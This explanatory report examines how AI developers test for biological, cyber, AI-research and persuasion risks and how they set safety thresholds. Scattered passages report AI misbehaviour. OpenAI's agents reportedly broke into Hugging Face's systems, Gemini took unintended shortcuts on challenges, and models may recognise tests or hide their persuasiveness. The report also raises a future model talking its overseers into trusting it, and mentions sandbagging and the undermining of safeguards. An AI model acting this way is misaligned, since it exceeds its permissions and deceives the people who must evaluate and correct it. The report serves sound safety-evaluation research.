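Tests of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons usually start with exam questions. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods and virology. An attacker would need this knowledge and much more, so a low score is reassuring but a high score proves little. Google also asked open-ended questions and checked whether the answers would give an attacker anything not already on the web. In red-teaming, experts went through an attack stage by stage and tried to get more help from the model than an internet search would offer. Gemini's answers were mostly accurate but lacked the detail that a poorly equipped attacker would need, and their main benefit was saving time.

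All these tests examine what a model writes, not what a person could do with it. Google DeepMind calls such evaluations "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", especially when the work depends on practical skills that people rarely learn from text. The questions have also become less useful for ruling out danger. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR concludes that these question sets are no longer enough by themselves.

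The next step is to test people in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, coordinated and helped to fund. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, did laboratory tasks without instruction. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The tasks modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product.

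Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and professional forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. So few people finished that the effect remains very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 people per group, four times as many as each group had. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in the trial, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval still included no effect. People with models did get further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

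Models help novices much more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed transcripts and notebooks from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often given bad advice, so the manual skill that laboratory work requires may not fully explain the gap. Of the 60 people with models who requested materials for the DNA assembly task, 31 used the wrong fragments or the wrong method, and 12 of the other 29 succeeded. The 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

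Even a precise trial of laboratory success would not establish how much a model raises the risk of severe harm. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would expect human-caused outbreaks to become twice as likely if a future trial found that models made novices five times as successful in the laboratory. That is an informed guess, and there is very little historical data to check it against.

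### Cyberattacks

Cyber tests are much easier to score than persuasion tests. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the tester hides a string of characters, the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to break in and find it. A program checks the answer, so no one has to judge whether the attack worked. The tester can then reset the system to its exact starting state and run the test again.

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 12 hard challenges of this kind, each covering one part of an attack, and counted a challenge as solved if any of at least ten attempts succeeded. The model solved 11, enough to put it above the alert threshold, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Google then tested it on 13 newer challenges that simulate a whole attack, from scouting a network to breaking into one machine after another. It completed none, and Google concluded that it was below the capability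 threshold.

These results still needed interpretation. On two of the 11 solved challenges, the model had found an unintended shortcut, and experts had to read the transcripts to judge whether it could have succeeded without one, which they thought it probably could. Thirteen challenges are also a small sample. A model able to complete a fifth of all such attacks would still fail all 13 in a random sample about one time in twenty.

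Translating a score into harm is harder. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this formula for each type of attack:

expected harm per year = number of attacks × probability of success × harm per successful attack

It resembles the formula for the extra actions that a persuasive model causes. In both, a capability test mainly informs one factor, the probability of success, and the developer has to estimate the rest. Anterola and colleagues take their capability evidence from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The simulation is repeatable, but they caution that it does not directly estimate how often real crimes succeed.

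The harm that cybercrime already causes is uncertain too. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that increased cybercrime by 1% could therefore add anywhere from $1 billion to $10 billion in damage a year. They chose most of the remaining values themselves, as illustrations. Even so, they found cyber risk suitable for a tentative numerical threshold, but judged the evidence on biological risk too limited to defend any number.

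OpenAI avoids this calculation for cyber by defining its Critical threshold as a specific capability, the unaided discovery and exploitation of unknown security flaws. Experts can recognise this capability, as OpenAI did with Astra. But good tests have not led the companies to agree on a threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic has none for cyberattacks. Anthropic's earlier policy listed the risk but left the exact threshold open, and the company dropped the category in February 2026.

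### AI research

Developers also set thresholds for models that could automate AI research, because progress might then outpace anyone's ability to supervise it. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that each take a human engineer several hours. The model scored well below the alert threshold, which makes a dramatic acceleration of AI research unlikely. A high score would not have shown that one was coming, because the tasks cover only a small part of what researchers do.

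The link to severe harm is weaker for automated AI research than for any other area. Google DeepMind does not try to calculate how a model's research ability would affect the risks, because the scenarios are abstract and have no precedent. It sets the thresholds at levels that, in its overall judgement, call for stronger safeguards. A developer that excluded persuasion from its thresholds because nobody can calculate the resulting harm would have to exclude automated AI research as well.

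Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold also applies if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and writes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". One problem was whether to count cases where AI tools sped up research but other factors slowed it, so that overall progress looked steady. Anthropic decided not to count them.

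A doubling in the speed of AI progress may become visible only after researchers have used a model for some time. One of Google's thresholds also requires that a model "has been used to accelerate AI development". Developers therefore already accept thresholds that depend partly on effects observed after a model is in use. However, those effects appear inside the company while it can still decide not to release the model, whereas the effects of months of persuasion would appear among customers.

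### Limits of all capability tests

Tests in any area stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that this had happened to most of Anthropic's tests of how well models work autonomously. By August 2026 it had also happened to the company's clearest tests of AI research ability, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Persuasion experiments have more room to detect improvement, because even the strongest models move the average participant by only about a seventh of the scale.

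Anthropic no longer names in advance the tests that will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and its current policy says it cannot yet specify them in much detail. Since October 2024 it has required an argument that a model is far enough from a threshold, partly because fixed tests may miss new dangers. At the time, it considered the science of evaluation too immature to calculate how large the safety margin should be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists other concerns, including that abilities might change suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that recognised a persuasion experiment could also hide how persuasive it is.

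*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model risks from AI. Methods from older industries offer limited help. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor or an aircraft might fail and estimate the probability of each, but there is no such list for general-purpose AI systems because people use them for almost anything.

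Trials with people have their own problems, whatever the subject. Signature Science cites a study that interviewed 16 practitioners who had measured how AI affects human performance in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and education. The practitioners struggled with models that changed quickly, comparison groups whose ordinary tools also improved, and participants who differed in their skill with AI. Four new leading models came out during the biology trial, and METR notes that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Persuasion researchers could adopt METR's proposal to run trials with people about twice a year and use them to check the quick tests that companies run on every model.

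### Persuasion compared with the other risks

The table compares the four areas by what a threshold requires of a measurement.

| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks severe harm | Weakly, through questions and harmless laboratory work | Fairly well for breaking in, less well for the damage that follows | Unknown, since Google does not model the harm | Fairly well for votes, weakly for ruinous fraud or sabotage |
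| Separates models above and below the threshold | Models now beat experts on most question sets, and the laboratory trial was too small | Well, until a model solves every challenge | Well on short tasks, until models reach the top score | Possible with thousands of people per model, but no company has published a limit |
| Gives the same result again | Yes for questions, unknown for the laboratory trial | Yes | Yes for short tasks, less so for judgements about the speed of progress | Similar results from one team, but large differences between subjects and control groups |
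| Finishes before release | Yes for questions, no for laboratory trials | Yes | Yes for short tasks, no for the speed of progress | Yes for single conversations, no for months of use |

Persuasion does worse than cyber on most of these requirements, but it compares well with biology and AI research. Its main advantage is that researchers can test some of it directly, for example by having a model discuss a real election with consenting voters. In the biology trial, by contrast, no participant made anything dangerous, and Hong and colleagues left out important parts of a real project, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory.

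Testing persuasion directly is also cheap. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, although METR says most of the cost was fixed. A 15-minute conversation in a persuasion experiment costs about £3, so $1.9 million would pay for more than 400,000 of them, before the recruitment platform's fees. If a persuasion experiment is too small, the company can recruit more people, whereas a biology team would need hundreds more novices and another summer.

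This advantage disappears when the feared harm is a single ruinous decision, because researchers then have to test a safer task instead, as they do in biology.

### A matter of degree

Biological thresholds involve matters of degree, as persuasion does, so someone has to choose where success begins. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. They did so after the trial had ended but before they knew which participants had used models, so the change could not favour either group. If limits on persuasion are arbitrary because it has no clear point of success, such as a hacker getting in, then biological limits are arbitrary too.

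The amount of help that counts as dangerous is also a choice. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" a team, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Google has also changed its alert threshold for biology. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the earlier version, and at first Google could not rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold itself. Gemini 3 Pro did at least as well on the published question sets but did not reach the alert threshold, because Google had revised its framework to reflect real-world harm more closely. Google's phrase for manipulation, "systematically and substantially", is no vaguer than the wording of many thresholds already in use.

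A more serious difference is that one successful biological attack could be a catastrophe, while mass persuasion becomes dangerous only when many small effects add up. A developer can therefore name a biological ability that no model should give to the public, but a limit on persuasion also depends on the audience. The harm from ordinary cybercrime also adds up this way, but OpenAI's cyber threshold avoids the problem by specifying a feat that a model must be capable of to reach it.

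Persuasion is dual-use, but so are the risks that thresholds already cover. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that information an AI uses to make a vaccine can also help someone create a bioweapon. Finding software flaws is likewise part of defending a network. Persuasion differs because its legitimate uses are so common. Few customers would notice if a model refused to discuss how to make a pathogen, but a model that avoided influencing anyone could not tutor a student or advise a patient. Restricting a model because of a false alarm about persuasion would therefore block many legitimate uses. This complicates the choice of safeguards but does not make a model's influence harder to measure.

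The hardest problem peculiar to persuasion is that the target is a person. A cyber tester can copy the target system and attack it a thousand times, but researchers can't undo a voter's exposure to an argument and test again, and simulated users are still poor substitutes for people. The biology trial also depended on people, and their use of the models varied widely. Some hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded an image for the model to examine. But those participants were trying to succeed, and researchers could train them to use the models better. In a persuasion experiment, training the participants would change how they respond to the model, which is what the researchers want to measure. People's responses also vary by topic and over time.

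For harms that require persuading only one person, a developer could adapt capture-the-flag exercises from cybersecurity. For example, a bank's employees could agree to security drills without knowing when they will happen. A model would then try to persuade one of them to approve a forbidden transfer in a copy of the payment system, where no money moves. The transfer would serve as the flag because it either goes through or it doesn't. Employees differ, so the test would need many of them. But the developer could set a threshold in advance, such as succeeding with more than a certain share of trained staff, without guessing the size of an audience.

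## Does poor measurement argue for dropping a risk or for more caution?

A developer with only weak tests can't be sure whether its new model is dangerous. It can ignore the risk until someone builds a better test, or assume the worst in the meantime. OpenAI has done both. It dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025, and in 2026 it applied its strictest safeguards to Astra when it knew only that the model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

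### The case for leaving persuasion out

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, the day after OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The clearest defence came from an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who stayed anonymous because his employer had not authorised him to speak. He thought it reasonable to deal with disinformation and other malicious persuasion through OpenAI's terms of service. He considered the risk hard to evaluate before release, and more amorphous and ambivalent than the risk of a model helping with a chemical attack or a cyberattack.

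His point about evaluation matters because a bad test can be worse than none. A company whose model gets a low score will tell regulators, customers and its own board that the model is below the threshold, and they may stop worrying. A company whose model gets a high score by chance will delay or restrict a harmless product. If dangerous models are rare, most alarms will be false. For example, if 2% of models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of those but also flags 30% of the harmless ones, about 95% of the models it flags will be harmless.

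Other remedies may also suit persuasion better than a threshold. Mass persuasion takes time and needs an audience, so a developer can often see a campaign as it builds on its platform and stop it. After release, the developer also learns who uses the model and for what, which it cannot learn from an experiment. A law can bind every developer, not only the companies that adopt a threshold. This matters because a small model that anyone can download was, after some tuning, about as persuasive as an older version of GPT-4o.

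OpenAI had such remedies in mind when it called for societal solutions. It cited its work with C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where digital content comes from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as an issue for society and regulators. He thought it was not yet clear how this would work in politics.

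All of these remedies have gaps. Labeling a text as AI-written may not protect its readers, since chatbots have persuaded many people who knew they were talking to a machine. Terms of service don't deter a propagandist who is willing to break them. Monitoring works only on the developer's own platform, and it seldom shows what users believed afterwards. Leaving the problem to the law would still involve measurement, because signatories to Europe's code of practice are asked to define risk tiers for manipulation based on what a model can do.

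Developers can also use these remedies alongside testing. OpenAI, for example, looks for hackers among its users and still tests how well its models can hack. The benefits of monitoring are therefore a reason not to rely on a test alone. A developer should stop using an invalid test, but the risk remains and the developer still has to decide what to do about it.

### The case for more caution

Mowshowitz objects to limiting a framework to specific, measurable dangers. He argues that a developer should track risks long before they become problems, and that OpenAI's approach could delay action until it is too late. He accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion. But he doubts that any society, even with advance warning, could cope with a model that reached OpenAI's old Critical level, meaning it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

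Mowshowitz suspects that persuasion failed OpenAI's requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He traces that requirement to Meta, and OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its criteria. He grants that the requirement makes some sense, since a company can leave a risk out if people can repair the harm once it starts. But with persuasion, the people who would have to repair the harm may be the ones the model has persuaded. A model at the Critical level could convince them that it was harmless, and might convince other AI systems too.

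No experiment has found anything close to this. The strongest effects so far were about 13 points out of 100 and mostly faded within ten months. But his argument concerns future models, so today's small effects do not refute it. Its weakness is that no test result could count against it. If a highly persuasive model could talk its testers out of their concerns, a reassuring result would prove nothing. But a randomised experiment doesn't depend on the testers' impressions of the model, because researchers who have never talked to it can analyse the results.

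Some critics were more worried about OpenAI's motives. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Goldman and Kahn that models were becoming more persuasive and wondered whether OpenAI was just chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be "a troubling trend" if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their models approached it. Her concern fits the timing, since OpenAI's models were one step below the level that would have blocked release. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company dropped a threshold for a good reason or because doing so was convenient.

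Letting developers ignore a risk until someone can measure it discourages even well-intentioned companies from building a good test, because the test would only add to their costs. Requiring safeguards until a developer can show that its model is harmless gives it a reason to build one, since it could then release harmless models without paying for safeguards. But this requirement also gives the developer a reason to design a test that clears every model. Outsiders can guard against this only if they know how the test works and what result would have counted as a failure. Google, for one, has not published its alert threshold for manipulation.

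Incentives also can't be the whole story, because Google built its test when no law required one.

### Two ways of keeping a risk under review

A developer can keep studying a risk without setting a full threshold for it. OpenAI, for example, has a list of Research Categories, which are risks it wants to study further, some because nobody can yet measure them rigorously. The list also includes capabilities that could undermine the safeguards against other risks. OpenAI commits to improving its threat models and tests for each category and to publishing summaries where it can, and its Safety Advisory Group periodically reviews the findings.

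The list has five entries: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, autonomous replication, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI admits that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons because much of the necessary information is classified, but it kept them on the list. Persuasion is on neither list, although researchers can test it on volunteers for a few pounds each.

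Mowshowitz thought persuasion belonged at least in the Research Categories, and he reports that OpenAI's own model o3 gave the same recommendation when he asked it. Including it would have added little burden, since listing a risk there doesn't by itself hold up a release. OpenAI says it still studies how persuasive its models are, so it may already be doing much of the work that listing would require. But it gave up the commitment to review the findings and consider whether they justify a threshold.

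OpenAI may not expect persuasion to cause harm on the scale its framework covers. But its document on legal duties, where the bar for severe harm is much lower, also treats manipulation differently from loss of control, a risk that is about as poorly understood. OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory, but it still describes them with examples, which it can revise as it learns more. The document has no tiers for manipulation, so nobody can tell what result would worry the company.

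Google has gone further by setting an exploratory threshold for manipulation and testing models against it. At this threshold, Google recommends security level 2+, as it does for weapons and cyberattacks, to protect the model from theft by insiders and by well-resourced groups that don't work for a state. It recommends the stricter levels 3 and 4 only for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Its reasons for stopping at 2+ for manipulation resemble its reasoning on cyberattacks, where it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage from a stolen model.

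Calling a threshold exploratory therefore doesn't have to make it weaker. Under Google's rules, a model that reached the manipulation threshold would need a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before Google could release it to outside users. But Google may be less prepared for manipulation than for its other risks. In its October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind assesses the model for manipulation at length, but the chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections only on cyberattacks and weapons. Google may have judged that the model didn't need safeguards against manipulation. If a later model does, the company will need evidence that those safeguards work.

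### How developers treat doubt about other risks

For weapons and cyberattacks, developers have often responded to uncertainty with more caution. If the evidence does not rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, Google DeepMind labels the model "cannot rule out" and applies safeguards. This puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is safe. Google applied the rule to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think until further analysis cleared the model on biological and other weapons risks. It kept safeguards in this area even for Gemini 3 Pro, which was below the alert threshold.

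Anthropic made a similar decision when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not shown that the model could substantially help people trying to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out as it had for every earlier model. It therefore released Opus 4 under its stricter standard, AI Safety Level 3, with better protection against theft of the model and filters aimed at a narrow range of questions about such weapons. Most users would rarely notice the filters, so a false alarm would affect them little.

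OpenAI's precautions for Astra were far more burdensome. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities and began to monitor every use of the model with tools. It estimates that the new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It also required its strictest security for work on Astra, which put a significant share of that work on hold. OpenAI took these precautions partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, not only because of doubt about Astra's score.

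Further tests justified the caution over Astra, but the caution over Deep Think proved unnecessary. Any such rule will produce some false alarms. Google could keep its false alarm short because it had better evidence to turn to and a threshold clear enough to tell when a model fell below it.

A "cannot rule out" rule is unworkable if its threshold is vague. If OpenAI restored its 2023 scale and applied its present standard of proof, it would have to show that a model was not as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". Nobody knows what evidence would show that, especially now that models have beaten champion debaters in text chats, so every leading model would remain under suspicion indefinitely. Before using such a rule for persuasion, a developer has to define a result that would clear a model, such as an effect on voting of less than 1 percentage point in a large enough experiment.

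### Cost, reversibility and severity

There may still be good reasons to treat persuasion more lightly than weapons. One is that a model that avoided influencing anyone would be of little use. That is a good argument against broad restrictions on persuasion but a weak one against narrow ones. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people on plainly harmful subjects, such as joining a terrorist group, and they remained useful commercial products. Limits on mass messaging and on networks of fake accounts would also not affect ordinary conversations.

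Persuasion is often easier to reverse than an epidemic. A company can withdraw a chatbot, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and most changes of opinion fade. But a national election result stands even if some voters later change their minds, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Reversibility therefore depends largely on how the developer releases the model, and a developer with doubts can start with a small audience. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public at first.

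OpenAI's own reason for dropping persuasion is severity, and it is the hardest reason to judge. A pathogen could kill thousands of people by a route that experts can describe. To cause comparable harm, a persuasive model would probably have to start a war, bring a dangerous government to power or talk someone into sabotage, and in each case other people would have many chances to intervene. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI had ignored context, and that persuasion might be "existentially dangerous" to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Some of those harms would be grave but fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe. The company could reasonably deal with them outside its framework, but it would then need another way to find out whether its models cause them.

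These differences support narrower safeguards and more use of gradual release, but they don't explain why a company would stop measuring. Measurement costs little compared with safeguards, and without it the company can't learn whether persuasion is still the milder risk.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what a weak test can and cannot contribute. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a new model is dangerous, that a dangerous model would cause $1 billion of harm, and that safeguards would halve the harm. The figures are invented. On average, the safeguards prevent:

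0.02 × $1,000 million × 0.5 = $10 million

The developer should use them if they cost less than that, including both its own expenses and the value customers lose. It can reach this conclusion without any test.

Now suppose it has the weak test described earlier, which flags 80% of dangerous models and 30% of harmless ones. The chance of a positive result is 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.3, or 31%. After a positive result, the chance that the model is dangerous is:

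0.016 / 0.31 = 5.2%

The safeguards are then worth about $26 million. After a negative result, the chance of danger is 0.004 / 0.69, or 0.6%, and the safeguards are worth about $3 million. A negative result from a weak test is therefore some evidence of safety, but much less than a developer might claim.

The test helps only if its result could change the decision, and that depends on what the safeguards cost.

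| Cost of safeguards | Best policy without a test | Best policy with the weak test | Average gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Always use them | Always use them | None |
| $5 million | Always use them | Use them after a positive result | $1.45 million |
| $15 million | Never use them | Use them after a positive result | $3.35 million |
| $30 million | Never use them | Never use them | None |

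If safeguards cost $2 million, the developer should use them whatever the test result. If they cost $30 million, even a positive result doesn't justify them. Between about $3 million and $26 million, a test that gives a false alarm for nearly a third of harmless models is still worth having if it costs less than the gain from using it.

A useless test flags dangerous and harmless models equally often, so the chance of danger stays at 2% and the safeguards are still worth $10 million. Poor measurement by itself is therefore not a reason to drop the risk or to be more cautious. The developer has to compare the likely harm with the cost of preventing it, as it would without the test.

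The calculation also shows when the anonymous researcher would be right to object to testing. Suppose the test is useless and flags 30% of all models at random, but the developer believes that it works as described above. If safeguards cost $5 million, the developer should always use them, for an average net benefit of $5 million. Instead, false assurance leads it to drop them after every negative result, which reduces the average benefit to $1.5 million. If safeguards cost $15 million, the developer should never use them, but it uses them whenever the test flags a model and loses $1.5 million on average. It can avoid both losses by finding out how good the test is, or by ignoring the results.

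Tests of persuasion vary widely in this respect. Shanghai AI Lab's simulated voter flagged six of the eight models that the lab's human trial had cleared, a false alarm rate of 75%. Even if the simulation never missed a dangerous model, a positive result would raise the value of the safeguards only from $10 million to about $13 million. A large experiment with people can measure changes in opinion far more accurately, but the link between those changes and severe harm is still uncertain.

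### When the probability and the loss are unknown

An obvious objection is that nobody knows whether the 2% and $1 billion figures are right. The safeguards would be worth $1 million if the chance of danger were 0.2%, and $100 million if it were 20%. Uncertainty about the size of the loss widens the range further, so a developer could choose figures that support whatever it already wants to do.

The same is true of the risks that thresholds already cover. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds rely on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies also scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown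 risks. Mowshowitz had criticised OpenAI for dropping "unknown unknowns" as a category, but most of the industry has the same weakness.

The calculation is still useful, because a developer can use it to find how likely the danger would have to be for the safeguards to be worth their cost. With a loss of $1 billion and safeguards that cost $5 million, that probability is 1%. People who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above 1%. If it isn't, the developer can look for cheaper safeguards. Safeguards that cost $500,000 would be worth it at a probability of 0.1%.

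Disagreement among experts tends to favour caution in this kind of calculation. Suppose that estimates of 0.2%, 2% and 20% seem equally plausible. The average is 7.4%, so the safeguards are worth $37 million, almost four times their value at the middle estimate. Most of that value comes from the highest estimate. If the developer gives it a weight of only 1% and splits the rest equally between the other two, the value falls to about $6 million. The result therefore depends heavily on how seriously the developer takes its most worried experts, and a company under commercial pressure may not be the best judge of that.

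The same arithmetic can seem to justify action against almost any imagined disaster, which is a familiar complaint about precaution. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because precautions carry risks too. Restricting AI persuasion has this problem. Chatbots have reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and a rule that stopped models from changing people's minds would also prevent that benefit.

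More modest versions of the principle avoid this problem. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The declaration was about the environment, but its conditions also fit AI persuasion. They would support narrow safeguards and gradual release for a persuasive model, but not a ban on a useful product because of a speculative danger.

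Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) argues that it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst case only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and face an unacceptable outcome if it goes wrong. Persuasion meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on what the safeguard blocks. Few people would miss a chatbot's help with recruiting terrorists, but many would miss its advice on their health or homework. The third condition clearly holds for a model that could convince almost anyone of anything, but it is doubtful for one that moves opinions by 13 points for a while.

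Others have debated how much evidence governments should require before they regulate AI. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a very high standard of evidence leads people to systematically neglect some risks. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They think the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence, and they list 15 ways for governments to encourage this. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defended evidence-based AI policy in the journal Science the same year, but they also wanted policy to help generate evidence.

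Putting evidence first suits persuasion well because good experiments are cheap. A regulator could require developers to test each leading model on enough people and to publish both the size of the effect and the result that would have triggered safeguards. Developers would then have less incentive to remain ignorant of the risk, and the rule wouldn't force them to hold back any model.

But a duty to gather evidence doesn't settle what to do with a model ready for release today. A developer that can't yet tell whether the model is dangerous could use safeguards that are worth having even if the probability of harm is low, release it first to a limited audience, and decide in advance which results would lead it to relax or tighten the safeguards.
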